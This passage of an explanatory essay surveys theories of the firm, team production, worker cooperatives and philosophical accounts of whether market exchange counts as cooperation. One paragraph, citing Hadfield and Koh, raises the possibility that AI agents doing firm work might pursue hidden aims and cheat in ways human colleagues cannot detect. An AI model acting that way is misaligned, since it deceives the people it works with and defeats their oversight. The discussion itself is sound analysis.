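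Coase's own answer was that using prices has a cost. People have to find out what the prices are and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A longer contract saves some of this trouble, but the buyer can't say far in advance exactly what he will want. A factory owner may know that she needs a worker for the year without knowing whether the job in March will be sanding or packing. The worker may not much mind which. So they sign a single contract in which the worker agrees, in return for pay, to obey directions "within certain limits". Coase thought that such a contract should state only the limits. A contract without limits would be voluntary slavery, and he cited a legal authority who held that it would be void.

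Suppose a pencil factory needs dozens of small services a month, and buying each one outside costs 2 in searching and haggling, on top of the price. If the managers organise the work themselves, the first service costs 0.2 to arrange, the second 0.4, the third 0.6 and so on, because they have more to keep track of. The factory should bring services inside until the next one would cost more than 2 to arrange. It would then organise ten services itself and save 9 a month compared with buying everything outside.

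Rising management costs are also Coase's main explanation for why one enormous firm doesn't run the whole economy. As a firm grows, each additional task becomes harder to organise, and managers make more mistakes about where to put people and machines. Inventions can move work into the firm or out to the market. If the telephone halves the cost of managing, our factory should bring twenty services inside, but if it halves the cost of using the market, the factory should keep only five.

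Coase accepted that a firm is a small planned economy. But governments impose economic planning on industry, he wrote, while firms "arise voluntarily" because they are more efficient. So a firm as he describes it passes the benefit test the same way a sale does, provided the workers really had a choice. Coase said little about why someone who has agreed to follow directions would follow them well.

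### Monitors and grocers

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz addressed that problem in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). Their basic example was two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck, which Wakefield would have called simple cooperation. An observer can weigh the cargo but can't tell how much each man contributed, so each has a reason to let the other do more of the lifting. Alchian and Demsetz called this kind of work team production and thought it was the main reason firms exist.

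Their remedy was a specialist who watches the other workers and adjusts their pay or replaces them based on what he sees. Since the specialist might shirk too, they proposed to let him keep whatever remains after everyone else is paid, so that he loses money if he monitors poorly. If he also has the right to hire and fire, and to sell his position, he closely resembles the owner of a traditional small business. The workers can gain from having him, because each would like the others not to shirk.

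The International Center for Law & Economics' *Alchian and Demsetz (1972), Dallas Cowboys Edition* quotes an example from the economist Steven Cheung. Before the communist regime, large groups of workers in China towed riverboats from the shore, and according to Cheung they "actually agreed to the hiring of a monitor to whip them". In a version that Anti-Dismal's *Cheung on Alchian and Demsetz* (2015) reprints, an American passenger on the Yangtze demands that someone stop the brutality. The captain replies that nothing can be done, since the men own the right to pull boats over that stretch of water and hired the overseer themselves. This is an anecdote that gives the captain's side and not the workers', but it illustrates what the theory requires, which is that people may reasonably pay for discipline that each of them would like to escape.

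Alchian and Demsetz also denied that employers have any special authority. An employer can tell a secretary to type a letter instead of filing a document, just as a customer can tell a grocer to hand over tuna instead of bread. If the grocer refuses, the customer can go elsewhere, and in their view an employer can do no more than that when a worker refuses. A worker can likewise "fire" an employer by quitting.

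This is the weakest part of the paper. An economics blog post, Anti-Dismal's *Just for fun theory of firm 9* (2009), gives a good reason to doubt it. A fired secretary loses the use of the desk, files and equipment, which the employer keeps, but a grocer who loses a customer still has the shop. A worker who needs the employer's equipment to be productive therefore has more to lose from a quarrel than a grocer with other customers. Both authors later retreated from the claim. According to Anti-Dismal's *Armen Alchian dies at age 98* (2013), Alchian said in 1984 that it was incorrect, and Demsetz called it "a mere aside" in 1995. The paper's explanation of monitoring doesn't depend on it.

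### Two partners who share everything

Alchian and Demsetz assumed that a monitor could see who was shirking. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström asked what happens when nobody can. Suppose two partners each choose an effort *a*, and their output is the sum of their efforts. For each partner, the tiredness and lost leisure are as bad as losing *a*²/2 units of output. An extra unit of effort always adds 1 to output, while the burden of a little more effort rises with *a*, so adding effort is worthwhile until *a* = 1. Output is then 2, each partner bears a burden of 0.5, and the total surplus is 1.

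If they share output equally, each partner receives only half of what extra effort produces, so each stops at *a* = 1/2, where the cost of extra effort equals that half. Total output falls to 1, each partner's effort costs 0.125, and the surplus is 0.75. Each partner ends up with 0.375 instead of 0.5.

A promise to work hard wouldn't help two partners who care only about their own payoff. If one keeps the promise and the other drops to 1/2, output is 1.5 and each receives 0.75. After subtracting the cost of effort, the shirker has 0.625 and the hard worker 0.25. Each partner does best with an effort of 1/2 whatever the other does, so this is a social dilemma like the common pot. Yet both are better off than with no partnership and no work, so they pass the benefit test but fail the temptation test.

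Larger teams fall further short of what they could produce. With ten partners and equal shares, each puts in 1/10 of full effort. Total output is 1, the same as with two shirking partners, when full effort would produce 10. The surplus is 0.95 out of a possible 5.

Changing how the partners share output does not solve this problem. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out a proof that no rule that always divides the whole output among the partners can keep them all at full effort. Suppose one partner cuts effort from 1 to 0.9. He saves effort worth 0.095, so deterring him requires cutting his pay by at least that much. But the partners can see only that output has fallen from 2 to 1.9, which either of them could have caused. The rule must therefore cut both partners' pay by at least 0.095, or 0.19 in all. Since output has fallen by only 0.1, the partners would have to discard another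 0.09, which they cannot do under a rule that distributes everything.

### The outsider who keeps the residual

Full effort becomes possible if the partners are willing to give up the output when it falls short of a target. Under one contract of the kind Border describes, each partner receives 0.9 if output reaches 2 and nothing if it falls short, and an outsider keeps whatever is left. If one partner works fully, the other comes out 0.4 ahead by also working fully and gets nothing by shirking. When both work, each therefore makes slightly more than the 0.375 they made by sharing everything, and the outsider gets 0.2, which brings the total surplus back to 1.

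The outsider does no work and doesn't have to monitor anyone. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* notes this difference from Alchian and Demsetz, whose account centers on monitoring. The outsider makes the punishment believable. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, explains that partners who had merely agreed to throw away a disappointing output would want to cancel the agreement when the time came. If the output were 1.9, both partners would rather share it, but an outsider with a legal claim to it would refuse to cancel the agreement.

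Partners do better when they give up part of their ownership so that they can trust each other. Rasmusen describes the manager in such a firm as an agent of the agents, a true "public servant". Holmström concluded that firms which partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships that distribute all their output among the workers. This strongly supports the idea of cooperation without altruism, since purely self-interested people produce the best joint result.

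But the outsider earns 0.2 if the partners succeed and much more if they fail, so he could gain by secretly promising one partner 0.5 to do nothing. The other would still produce 1, which the outsider would keep. He and the idle partner would each end up with 0.5, and the honest partner would lose 0.5. Real shareholders usually gain when a firm does well, so the contract isn't a very good description of ordinary share ownership.

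The partners also have to expect full effort from each other. If one expects the other to do nothing, he would need an effort of 2, at a cost of 2, to earn his 0.9, so he will do nothing too. A partner who puts in only 0.7 can still get his share if the other would rather make up the difference than lose everything. Rasmusen notes that the contract makes full effort one possible outcome without guaranteeing it, so the partners still need some confidence in each other.

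Partners can sometimes manage without an outsider. Rasmusen shows that if they fear risk enough, or have enough to lose, they can agree to punish someone at random whenever output falls short. The most effective version is a "massacre", in which all but one of the partners pay and the remaining one takes the proceeds. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), written for Holmström's Nobel prize, also cites later work in which partners often come close to full effort while sharing all the output. Holmström's argument assumes that partners can't see one another working, so it doesn't apply to those who can.

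All these theories assume human limits. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask what would happen if AI agents did much of the work. Designers might be able to remove the incentive to shirk, and agents that share information almost instantly could make much larger firms worth running. But people can't be sure what such agents are really pursuing, and the agents might cheat in ways their human colleagues can't detect.

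### What contracts leave out

Holmström became much more doubtful about pay schemes after his 1982 result, which could suggest that a firm needs only the right one. In his first job, at a Finnish conglomerate, he had proposed that its factories compete for investment funds in something like a market. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), he calls this attempt a failure and says that efforts to "bring the market inside the firm" are generally misguided.

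Most jobs consist of several tasks, some of which are hard to measure. A bank can count the accounts its staff open each day, but it can't easily measure whether customers trust them. If the bank pays well for new accounts, staff may neglect their other work. Some staff at Wells Fargo, which rewarded new accounts, opened ones that customers hadn't asked for. The bank made about $2.6 million from these accounts and paid $185 million in penalties, and thousands of employees lost their jobs. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a field experiment in Chinese factories in which piece rates raised output but lowered quality.

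Holmström observes that firms use performance pay sparingly and pay most employees a fixed wage. His theory can explain why. If an essential part of the job is impossible to measure, the best bonus for the measurable part may be zero. In his model, employees without a bonus make an effort only if they find some amount of work worth doing for its own sake. Ambition can also motivate them, since good work may lead to a better job offer later, but this doesn't apply to someone about to retire. In such jobs, the theory of incentives relies on motives that the pay scheme doesn't supply.

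Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, had started from those motives. In *The Functions of the Executive* (1938), he defined a formal organization as "a system of consciously coordinated activities or forces of two or more persons". He thought such an organization needed communication, people willing to contribute, and a common purpose, but members didn't have to adopt that purpose as a personal goal. A telephone engineer may care mainly about his salary and his friends at work, but he has to understand and accept that the common purpose is to keep the lines open. Some people in the pencil's supply chain have never heard of pencils, so Barnard's firm comes closer than that chain to passing the intention test.

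Barnard also argued that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. Each employee has a "zone of indifference", a range of orders they will follow without question, and managers can widen or narrow it by how they treat people. Coase's contract also has limits, but Barnard was more interested in how far people would go within them.

Herbert Simon argued in *Organizations and Markets* (1991) that economists gave far too much weight to contracts. He imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope shows firms as solid green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor would see mostly green, and might be surprised to hear humans call it a market economy. Simon argued that rewards and supervision could not by themselves explain how well firms work. Most firms would come to a halt if employees did only what their managers could enforce, which is why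 "working to rule" is an effective form of protest. Firms work as well as they do because employees also identify with them. Employees come to think of the firm as "we", take pride in its success, and use its goals to decide what to do when nobody has given an order.

Simon's claim is close to one that contract theorists have made. Alchian and Demsetz wrote in 1972 that a team with a spirit of loyalty would shirk less and be more efficient, but they didn't build a theory on it. In the two-partner example, an employee who cared about his partner's gain as much as his own would choose an effort of 1 without any outsider, because he would value the whole output. With half as much concern, he would choose 0.75. So a firm can gain a lot from modest loyalty, which helps explain why managers try to encourage it.

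George Akerlof's *Labor Contracts as Partial Gift Exchange* (1982) put a similar idea into economic terms. Its main example comes from the sociologist George Homans, who studied ten young women recording customers' payments for a utility company. The company required 300 entries an hour, and the women averaged 353, although the faster ones earned no more. An employer interested only in output would have raised the standard, and a worker interested only in her wage would have slowed down. Akerlof argued that each side gave the other a little more than it had to. The women worked faster than the rule required, while the company paid them more than they could expect elsewhere and went easy on the slower ones. Such gifts are only partly altruistic, since each side expects something in return.

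Uri Gneezy and John List tested the idea in *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work* (2006). They hired students for a day's data entry in a university library at $12 an hour, and told some of them on arrival that they would get $20 an hour instead. The students with the raise entered an average of 51.7 books in the first 90 minutes, 27 percent more than the others' 40.7. After that the difference largely disappeared. In a second experiment, door-to-door fund-raisers given a surprise raise collected much more than the others before lunch, but not significantly more afterwards. Gneezy and List calculated that the employer would have got more for the same money by paying the ordinary wage to more people.

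The groups were small and the jobs lasted a day, so the workers had little time to become attached to anyone. Sebastian Kube, Michel Maréchal and Clemens Puppe ran a similar library experiment in *The Currency of Reciprocity* (2012). A surprise cash bonus worth about a fifth of the wage raised output by around 5 percent, while a gift-wrapped thermos of the same value raised it by about 25 percent. In another of their experiments, workers who were paid less than they had expected produced about 20 percent less, while those who were paid more didn't produce more.

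These experiments support Akerlof's premise that workers care about how an employer treats them. They offer less support for the idea that firms can get extra effort by paying generous wages. The result for pay cuts is stronger and suggests that people are quicker to withdraw goodwill than to increase it. That would make goodwill valuable to a firm, since any contract leaves employees many ways to do a worse job.

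### Cooperation under command

Karl Marx had no doubt that factory workers cooperate. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), he said that workers cooperate when many of them work side by side in the same process, or in different but connected ones. He also thought that large-scale work needs direction, just as an orchestra needs a conductor while a single violinist can direct himself. He objected to who directed the work in factories and why.

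Marx argued that a capitalist's direction has two parts. One is coordinating the work, which any large group needs, as an orchestra needs a conductor. The other is controlling people who don't share the owner's aim of making a profit and who would resist if they could. He compared the factory to an army, with managers as officers and foremen as sergeants who command in the name of capital. The employer brings the workers together by buying each one's labour separately, and by the time they begin to cooperate, the labour process already belongs to him.

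He added that the employer pays for each worker's individual capacity and gets the group's additional power for nothing. If Wakefield was right that two men together can do more than four working separately, an employer who hires two at the wage each could earn alone keeps the whole difference. This is compatible with the theory of the firm, which is mainly about how joint work increases the total rather than how people divide it. The workers' share depends on their bargaining power, which depends on what else they could do for a living.

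Marx also mocked writers who praised the strict organization of the workshop but denounced any conscious planning of the whole economy, saying it would turn society into one immense factory. Coase gave them a better answer seventy years later. If the costs of management rise as an organization grows, a person can consistently favour planning in a workshop and oppose it for a country. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that the workshop's owner should have so much power.

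The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson revived that complaint in *Private Government* (2017). She defines private government as arbitrary and unaccountable power over the people it governs, and argues that most American workplaces fit the definition. Her examples include shop workers who queue unpaid while managers search their bags, and poultry workers whose employer won't let them go to the toilet. Most American employers can also dismiss people for what they say or do outside work. She compares Alchian and Demsetz's argument about quitting to saying Mussolini wasn't a dictator because Italians could emigrate.

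Anderson accepts much of Coase's argument. She grants that a firm may well need managers who can give orders without negotiating each one, and she doesn't propose to abolish them. She argues that this need explains why there is a hierarchy, but not why its power should extend to workers' private lives or why they should have no say in it. An employer doesn't need control over someone's political opinions to move him from sanding to packing. She would give workers a voice in how firms govern them, and she points to German firms, where workers elect representatives to company boards.

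In the same book, the economist Tyler Cowen replied that competition for workers gives employers a reason to offer freedom and dignity as well as pay. Some of the rules that Anderson dislikes also protect other employees, for instance from colleagues who abuse them online. Banning such rules might leave workers with lower wages or less pleasant colleagues. His argument is plausible for workers with several good offers, but much less so for people who would struggle to find another job. Even where it holds, it shows only that employers have reasons to use their power with restraint, not that they lack it.

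People who take orders may or may not be cooperating. The members of an orchestra play together although one person sets the tempo, and a lifeboat crew obey the coxswain while sharing an aim more completely than most traders do. Orders make it doubtful that people are cooperating when those who receive them don't value the aim and have no real way to refuse. Friedman's contrast between cooperation and command is too simple here, because people can join a firm through a voluntary exchange and then work under command every day.

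### Firms that belong to their workers

Worker cooperatives can separate Marx's two kinds of direction. The members own the firm and usually elect its managers or the board that appoints them. They still need someone to coordinate the work, but the managers answer to the people they direct. If Holmström's two-partner example described cooperatives well, their members would shirk badly.

Worker cooperatives mostly don't seem to be less productive than conventional firms. In *Participation and Productivity* (1995), Ben Craig and John Pencavel compared plywood mills in the American Pacific Northwest and estimated that cooperatives produced between 6 and 14 percent more than conventional mills from the same inputs. In *Productivity, Capital, and Labor in Labor-Managed and Conventional Firms* (2012), Fathi Fakhfakh, Virginie Pérotin and Mónica Gago found that French cooperatives were at least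 as productive as conventional firms. In several industries, the conventional firms would have produced more with the same workers and capital if they had organised production as the cooperatives did.

One reason may be that members monitor each other. In *Workplace Democracy* (1986), Edward Greenberg described a plywood mill that quadrupled its number of line supervisors and foremen after it switched from worker to ordinary ownership. The worker-owners had looked after the machines and cleared bottlenecks without being told to. Holmström's theorem assumes that partners can see only their total output, which is rarely true of people on the same production line.

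Cooperatives also last fairly well. In *Are Worker-Managed Firms More Likely to Fail Than Conventional Enterprises?* (2014), Gabriel Burdín examined records of Uruguayan firms from 1997 to 2009. He found that, excluding the very smallest firms, worker-managed ones were nearly 30 percent less likely to close in any given period. This may be partly because members would rather cut their own pay than lose their jobs. In Italy, Pencavel, Luigi Pistaferri and Fabiano Schivardi (2006) found that wages were about 14 percent lower on average in cooperatives than in conventional firms and varied more, while employment was steadier.

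Comparisons like these can mislead because people choose to form cooperatives, and they may do so mainly in trades that suit them, or attract unusually committed workers. Eduardo Montero's *Cooperative Property Rights and Development* (2022) avoids much of this problem by studying a land reform in El Salvador. In 1980 the government turned estates into cooperatives if their owner held more than 500 hectares in total, so Montero could compare properties whose owners were above and below that limit. The cooperatives grew less sugar and coffee and more maize and beans. They were less productive than the private estates at cash crops but more productive at staples, and their workers had higher and more equal incomes. Unlike workers who chose to join a plywood cooperative, these farm workers became owners by government decree, and their cooperatives had mixed results but did not collapse.

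Even if cooperatives can do this well, they are rare, partly because many workers can't afford to buy the machines, and those who can have good reason not to put their savings and their job in the same firm. Henry Hansmann, in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), stressed the difficulty of governing them. Members with similar jobs can agree fairly easily on pay and investment, but welders, accountants and drivers will want different things and may spend a lot of time arguing. Outside investors, by contrast, tend to agree that they want a profit. This helps explain why worker ownership is common among lawyers, who do much the same work as their partners, and rare in large manufacturing firms.

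## The view that markets coordinate people who do not cooperate

Some writers conclude that the graphite miner in Read's essay isn't cooperating with the loggers in Oregon, because he may not know that anyone makes pencils. Members of a plywood cooperative, by contrast, know whom they are working with and what they are making. Several of these writers greatly admire markets. They can accept everything Friedman wrote about prices, and agree that nearly everyone gains, while still holding that the miner's work merely fits together with the loggers' work.

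### Admirers of the market who distrust the word

Hayek thought a great merit of the market order was that its members don't have to agree on what they want. In a 1976 passage quoted by Sheldon Richman in an essay for the Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian organisation, Hayek wrote that people had discovered how to live in peace and benefit one another without sharing aims. He accepted that this means people sometimes help to achieve ends they would disapprove of if they knew about them. A pacifist may mine graphite that ends up in a missile. If he found out, he would surely deny that he had been cooperating with the army.

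In *The Fatal Conceit*, Hayek applied this thought to the word "cooperation" itself. He thought the common idea that cooperation is better than competition showed how poorly people understand markets. Cooperation, he wrote, "presupposes a large measure of agreement on ends as well as on methods". He thought it made sense in a small group whose members share habits and beliefs, but very little sense when people have to adapt to circumstances that nobody foresaw. The scattered users of tin in his 1945 essay, for example, could hardly have met and agreed to use less of it.

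This is a good argument against running an economy by agreement, but a weaker one for restricting the word "cooperation". Five pages earlier, Hayek credited Adam Smith with seeing that people had stumbled on ways of "ordering human economic cooperation" that go beyond anyone's knowledge. He seems to have used the word strictly when others were using it to argue against competition, and loosely otherwise. Traders also come closer to his strict standard than he allowed. They don't agree on ends, but nearly all accept the same methods of property, contract and payment, and Hayek himself wrote that only rules can unite so large an order.

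In the strict sense, hunting bands and families cooperate. Hayek warned that family rules would destroy the wider economy if people applied them there, and that market rules would crush families. He also thought solidarity and altruism still help people collaborate in the many smaller groups within a market order, which presumably include some firms.

Daniel Klein, an economist at George Mason University, made the restriction explicit. In a book that Richman discusses, he defines cooperation as "entailing mutual consciousness among the cooperators". He supports the definition with a history of the word "coordination". Klein and Orsborn (2009), in *Concatenate Coordination and Mutual Coordination*, searched major works and leading journals and found that economists had used the word in two senses. The first, which they call concatenate coordination, means that the parts of an arrangement link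 up well, whether or not anyone notices. From about 1880 economists used it to describe how someone arranges the jobs and machines in a firm, or the routes in a transport system. In the 1930s Hayek, Coase and others at the London School of Economics extended it to arrangements that no actual person oversees. The second sense, mutual coordination, came from game theory. It means that people knowingly adjust to each other, as when two friends who have lost touch in New York both go to Grand Central station because each expects the other to think of it.

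The pencil's makers achieve a good deal of concatenate coordination. Mutual coordination occurs between a logger and the mill that buys his logs, but not between the logger and the miner.

The owner of a firm can look over its parts and judge by the profits whether they fit, but nobody looks over the whole economy. Klein (2010), in *Unfolding the Allegory behind Market Communication and Social Error and Correction*, argues that people who praise the economy's arrangement are therefore imagining a being who looks over it. He makes the same point about Hayek's claim that prices communicate. A supermarket that marks a carton of eggs $1.89 literally tells the shopper only that she can have it for that price. Nobody tells her to buy eggs, or tells a chest maker to leave some cedar for the schools. Klein is happy for economists to keep using the allegory if they are ready to explain it, and thinks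 they can then defend calling free enterprise a system of cooperation, though he would count only the deal between logger and mill as literal cooperation.

Richman thinks this concedes too much. He points out that the wider usage goes back at least to the eighteenth century, and that the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises almost called his main treatise *Social Cooperation*. He adds that he has never confused anyone by describing the market as cooperation. But a familiar usage can still blur the difference between coordination and cooperation.

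Richman has a better argument about the single exchange. He says that traders have separate ends but unite for a moment to help each other towards them, and that "I'll help you if you help me" sounds like cooperation. It does, and Klein could agree. But Richman then extends the point to the whole market on the ground that it is a series of such exchanges, and two people who each cooperate with a third don't necessarily cooperate with each other. A printer who produces leaflets for both candidates in an election cooperates with each of them, but that doesn't mean the candidates are cooperating with each other.

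Richman also suggests that any thoughtful person can see that all traders have a common interest in private property and free exchange. If everyone saw this, and knew that the others did, the market would be closer to a joint effort that people knowingly took part in. But he shows only that people could see it. On this argument, whether the miner is cooperating with the logger depends on how well they both understand political economy.

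Klein had also objected that a free economy contains competition and deception as well as cooperation. Richman answers that competition arises when people are free to choose whom to cooperate with. This fairly describes a shopper choosing between two bakers, but it leaves open whether the bakers cooperate with each other.

### A sale and a supply chain as joint acts

Klein's "mutual consciousness" is rather vague, since enemies in a trench war are very conscious of each other. Philosophers have worked out more exact conditions, often starting from Margaret Gilbert's example of two people walking side by side down a crowded street. They may be walking together, or they may be strangers who happen to keep pace and take care not to collide, and an observer might not be able to tell which. Bratman (2008) calls the strangers' case a "coordinated concatenation" of activities, which is very close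 to Klein's term, and asks what we would have to add to make it a shared activity.

Michael Bratman's account of cooperation is mainly about intentions. Suppose two people paint a house together. Each intends that they paint it, and intends this to come about partly through the other's intention, which rules out tricking the other into it. Their detailed plans must be compatible, which they aren't if one insists on red and the other on blue. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, a discussion of Bratman's later work, lists further conditions, including common knowledge of the whole arrangement and interdependence, meaning that each keeps the intention only while the other does. The painters must also respond to each other as they work, with the joint aim in view. In 1992 Bratman had also required a commitment to mutual support, so that one painter will steady the ladder if the other needs it.

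A sale across a shop counter meets this standard surprisingly well. In the sale at 8, both people intend the exchange, and each intends it to happen through the other's agreement, which is how a sale differs from a theft. Their plans conflict while the seller holds out for 9.50 and the buyer for 6.50, but they are compatible at 8. Either would drop the intention if the other did, and both know this. The seller fetches the item from the back room and waits while the buyer looks for her money. He does this for the money, but Bratman's painters may also have different reasons for wanting the house painted.

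In *Why are markets social groups?*, Balcerowski counts a transaction as collective action on the minimal ground that both sides share a standard for success, though he notes that it seems to lack a shared goal and could be described as two individual acts. A swindler and his victim have different standards, which may be why a swindle doesn't feel like a joint act. Some modern trades still fit this account badly. When a broker's computer matches a woman's order for shares with a stranger's, neither person has any intention about the other in particular.

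The pencil supply chain fails nearly every condition for cooperation. The miner doesn't intend that he and the loggers make pencils, so there is no common plan for his own plans to fit into. If the woman who fits the erasers resigns, his intentions don't change. He responds to changes in demand, but only as they reach him through his wages or his employer's orders, and he has no joint aim in doing so.

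Gilbert's own theory leads to the same conclusion for a different reason. She thinks people who act together are jointly committed, so each is entitled to rebuke the other for dropping out. A buyer who agrees a price and then walks off owes the seller at least an explanation. If the miner stops turning up, the mine's manager may complain, but the eraser fitter has no standing to do so. On both theories, a pencil can result from thousands of small joint acts that don't add up to one large joint act.

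### Cooperation without a shared intention

A premise of the argument so far is that people who cooperate must share an intention. Jules Salomone-Sehr argues in *Cooperation* (2022) that a shared intention is neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation.

His main counterexample is a large firm. A woman on the assembly line may do her job well without caring about the firm's profits or knowing what her part is for. She and her workmates don't each intend some common result. The firm doesn't need to have a group intention either, since the director of an old-fashioned firm may decide everything alone, and the intentions are then his. Yet it would be odd to deny that the people on the line are cooperating.

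Salomone-Sehr gives a smaller example from a climbing gym. Claude is on the wall when his friend Dominique, who wants to practise teaching, starts calling out which holds to grab. He would prefer to be left alone but doesn't want to offend her, so he follows her directions until she loses interest. Salomone-Sehr counts this as cooperation, even though only Dominique intends that she teach Claude, and Claude could politely leave without her permission.

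To show that a shared intention isn't enough for cooperation, he describes two footballers, Azealia and Bryn, who can score only if one of them doesn't try to outshine the other. Bryn threatens Azealia until she agrees to let Bryn take the glory. They may then fully share an intention to score that way, but we still wouldn't call it cooperation. Bratman gives another case, in which prisoners of war and their captors share an intention to build a bridge.

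Salomone-Sehr therefore proposes two conditions for cooperation. People's activities must interlock in service of a common purpose, and nobody may undermine anyone else's agency, for instance by coercing or exploiting them. Two boxers in a clinch constantly adjust to each other but have no common purpose. Two people who separately pick up bottles on the same beach have the same purpose, but their activities don't interlock. People hurrying through a crowded underground station do cooperate, in his view, because they avoid collisions and so share the space.

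This considerably weakens the argument that the pencil-makers do not cooperate, because it means that people can cooperate without a shared intention. The miner's work certainly interlocks with the factory's. When the factory orders graphite, it makes a request as part of a single project, and Salomone-Sehr thinks that people who carry out such requests can serve a common purpose without caring about it or even knowing what it is.

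It is less clear that this applies to the whole chain. At the gym and in the old-fashioned firm, one person's plan covers everyone involved, whereas Read's point was that nobody plans the pencil's production. The growers of the loggers' coffee and the makers of the brass band are filling orders for different projects. The commuters are the closest comparison, since nobody plans their movements either. If avoiding collisions counts as a common purpose, then keeping one another supplied might count too. But then the two strangers keeping pace on the pavement also cooperate, and "cooperation" no longer marks the contrast that Bratman began with. Salomone-Sehr accepts that his notion is weak and considers this a virtue. His example of people who merely act in parallel comes from a market. Investors who each sell their shares in a company, and so happen to ruin it, do not act together, unlike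 investors who sell as a boycott.

Salomone-Sehr's other condition can exclude people whom Friedman would include. Exploited workers may be better off than the unemployed, so their jobs pass the benefit test, but he denies that they and their employers cooperate. On his account, the footballers' problem can arise in any workplace, and a manager may make it worse by getting staff to care about profits they won't share. Bagchi (2022), in *Constraint without Closeness*, draws out what this means for contracts. The parties needn't be close, but each must sustain the other's capacity to make choices that advance their own interests and values. She adds that lawyers still have to work out which rules would secure this.

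### Rawls and the terms of cooperation

John Rawls (1985) also wrote, in *Justice as Fairness*, that cooperation "is distinct from merely socially coordinated activity". His example of mere coordination is people following orders from a central authority, not people trading in a market, so his distinction applies more directly to the Friedmans' army than to their pencil.

For Rawls, cooperation has three elements. The participants follow publicly recognised rules that they accept as properly regulating their conduct. The terms are fair, in that each participant could reasonably accept them provided everyone else does, and all who do their part benefit. Each participant also has some good of their own to pursue. None of this requires the participants to know one another or to share an aim beyond the rules, so the citizens of a large country could meet these conditions while trading with strangers.

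Rawls's requirement of fair terms is much harder to check by looking at a sale, because those terms concern society's main institutions, including how they divide benefits between people and between generations. The same sale at 8 might therefore belong to a cooperative scheme in one country and not in another, because the countries differ in who could go to school or inherit land. Rawls also doesn't share Friedman's emphasis on voluntary entry, since he notes that people are born into a society rather than joining it voluntarily. They would cooperate in his sense if they could accept its terms as free and equal citizens.

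The pencil poses a problem for Rawls that a national economy wouldn't, because he was describing a single democratic society and the graphite comes from Ceylon. The miner and the American factory worker live under different laws and share no institutions of the kind he had in mind. Their countries may trade on terms that both could reasonably accept, but Rawls's essay gives us no ready way to say so.

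### Serving in order to be served

The objections so far concern what the miner knows or the terms he works under. Other critics object to his reason for serving his customers, and would hesitate to call his work cooperation even if he knew every customer by name and got a fair price.

In *Why Not Socialism?* (2009), the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen imagines friends on a camping trip who have different equipment and skills but all want everyone to have a good time. He then imagines that some of them start to bargain. Harry demands the best fish because he is the best fisherman. Sylvia finds an apple tree and will say where it is only in return for fewer chores. Morgan wants a better dinner before he lets anyone near the well-stocked pond his father left him nearby. Most people would find these campers unbearable, though each is acting as a sensible trader would.

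In a passage that Econlib reproduces, Cohen says that he needn't be "a sucker" who serves people who could serve him in return but won't. But he values both serving you and being served by you, and doesn't regard the first merely as a means to the second. Unlike a trader, who gives in order to get something back, Cohen's camper gives because you need or want something, though he also expects "a comparable generosity" from you.

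The seller and the camper differ in whether they would be happy to receive without giving. If the seller in our sale could take the price of 8 and keep the good, he would be 6 better off than if he handed it over and, as a trader, would have nothing to regret. A camper who got out of all the cooking would have missed part of what he came for.

The critic on Econlib asks whether this is clearly distinct from a market relationship, and whether people in markets might also enjoy serving others. *Friendly Morality*, a reply to Cohen on a libertarian website, argues that friends expect value for value too. If you look after someone's dog, you will ask them first when you need the same favour, and people will think badly of them if they refuse without good reason.

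Both are right that expecting a return doesn't separate friends from traders, but Cohen had already included that expectation in his ideal. The better test is how each treats someone who can't repay. Cohen exempts people who are unable to serve in return, so his campers will feed a friend who breaks her leg on the first day. A shopkeeper who gave goods to every customer without money would soon go out of business. Many shopkeepers do enjoy being useful, and Cohen's complaint applies to them only to the extent that they would stop if it became unprofitable. The economists Luigino Bruni and Robert Sugden go further, arguing that traders can intend each other's benefit as part of a joint act.

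Cohen's argument depends heavily on the campers taking their trip together. Jonny Thakkar's *Neo-Socialism* (2012) argues that Cohen's own justification for extending the trip's spirit to society fails, and tries to repair it with Gilbert's idea that joint action creates special rights and responsibilities. If citizens resemble the campers in this respect, they may have some obligation to produce with one another's needs in mind. This repair works only if citizens are doing something together. The pencil-makers seemed not to be, so a socialist who takes this route has reason to hope that Friedman was right that they cooperate and wrong only about the motives cooperation needs.

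Cohen can accept that traders help each other and that each gains, but he thinks the market lacks cooperation that people value for its own sake. He also admits that socialists don't know how to design an economy based on such cooperation, and he sees this, rather than human selfishness, as the main obstacle.

### Rivals

Cohen compares buyers and sellers with friends. But much of the unfriendliness in markets is between people on the same side of the market, such as the two bakers, or the chest makers and pencil makers who want the same cedar. *Pitting People Against Each Other* (Hussain 2020) is about this rivalry.

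Waheed Hussain begins with a physics department that has two junior professors, each with a 50 percent chance of a permanent post. Under the original rules, each gets a post if her work is good enough, regardless of how the other does. The department then changes the rules so that only the better of the two can stay. Each still has a 50 percent chance, and the contest is fair. But now every paper one of them publishes pushes the other closer to losing her career, and each has a strong reason to ignore what she is doing to her colleague. Hussain thinks the new rules are worse because of what they give the two professors reason to do, even if the two are such good friends that they never fall out.

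He also denies that scarcity alone makes people rivals. If two patients need the only available kidney, the hospital might hold a lottery or have them play tennis for it. Their interests conflict either way, but only the tennis match makes each patient's success depend on defeating the other.

Hussain doesn't object to competition as such, which he thinks often develops people's talents and puts resources to good use. He is concerned about institutions that people can't easily leave and that control important goods. His main example is a labour market in which workers need a job to afford health insurance and there are fewer jobs than people looking for them. Each applicant who succeeds damages someone else's access to medical care, and she can't let that stop her. By contrast, the chest makers who lost some cedar to the schools were worse off by about 25 in total, which is probably well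 within what he calls "friendly" competition.

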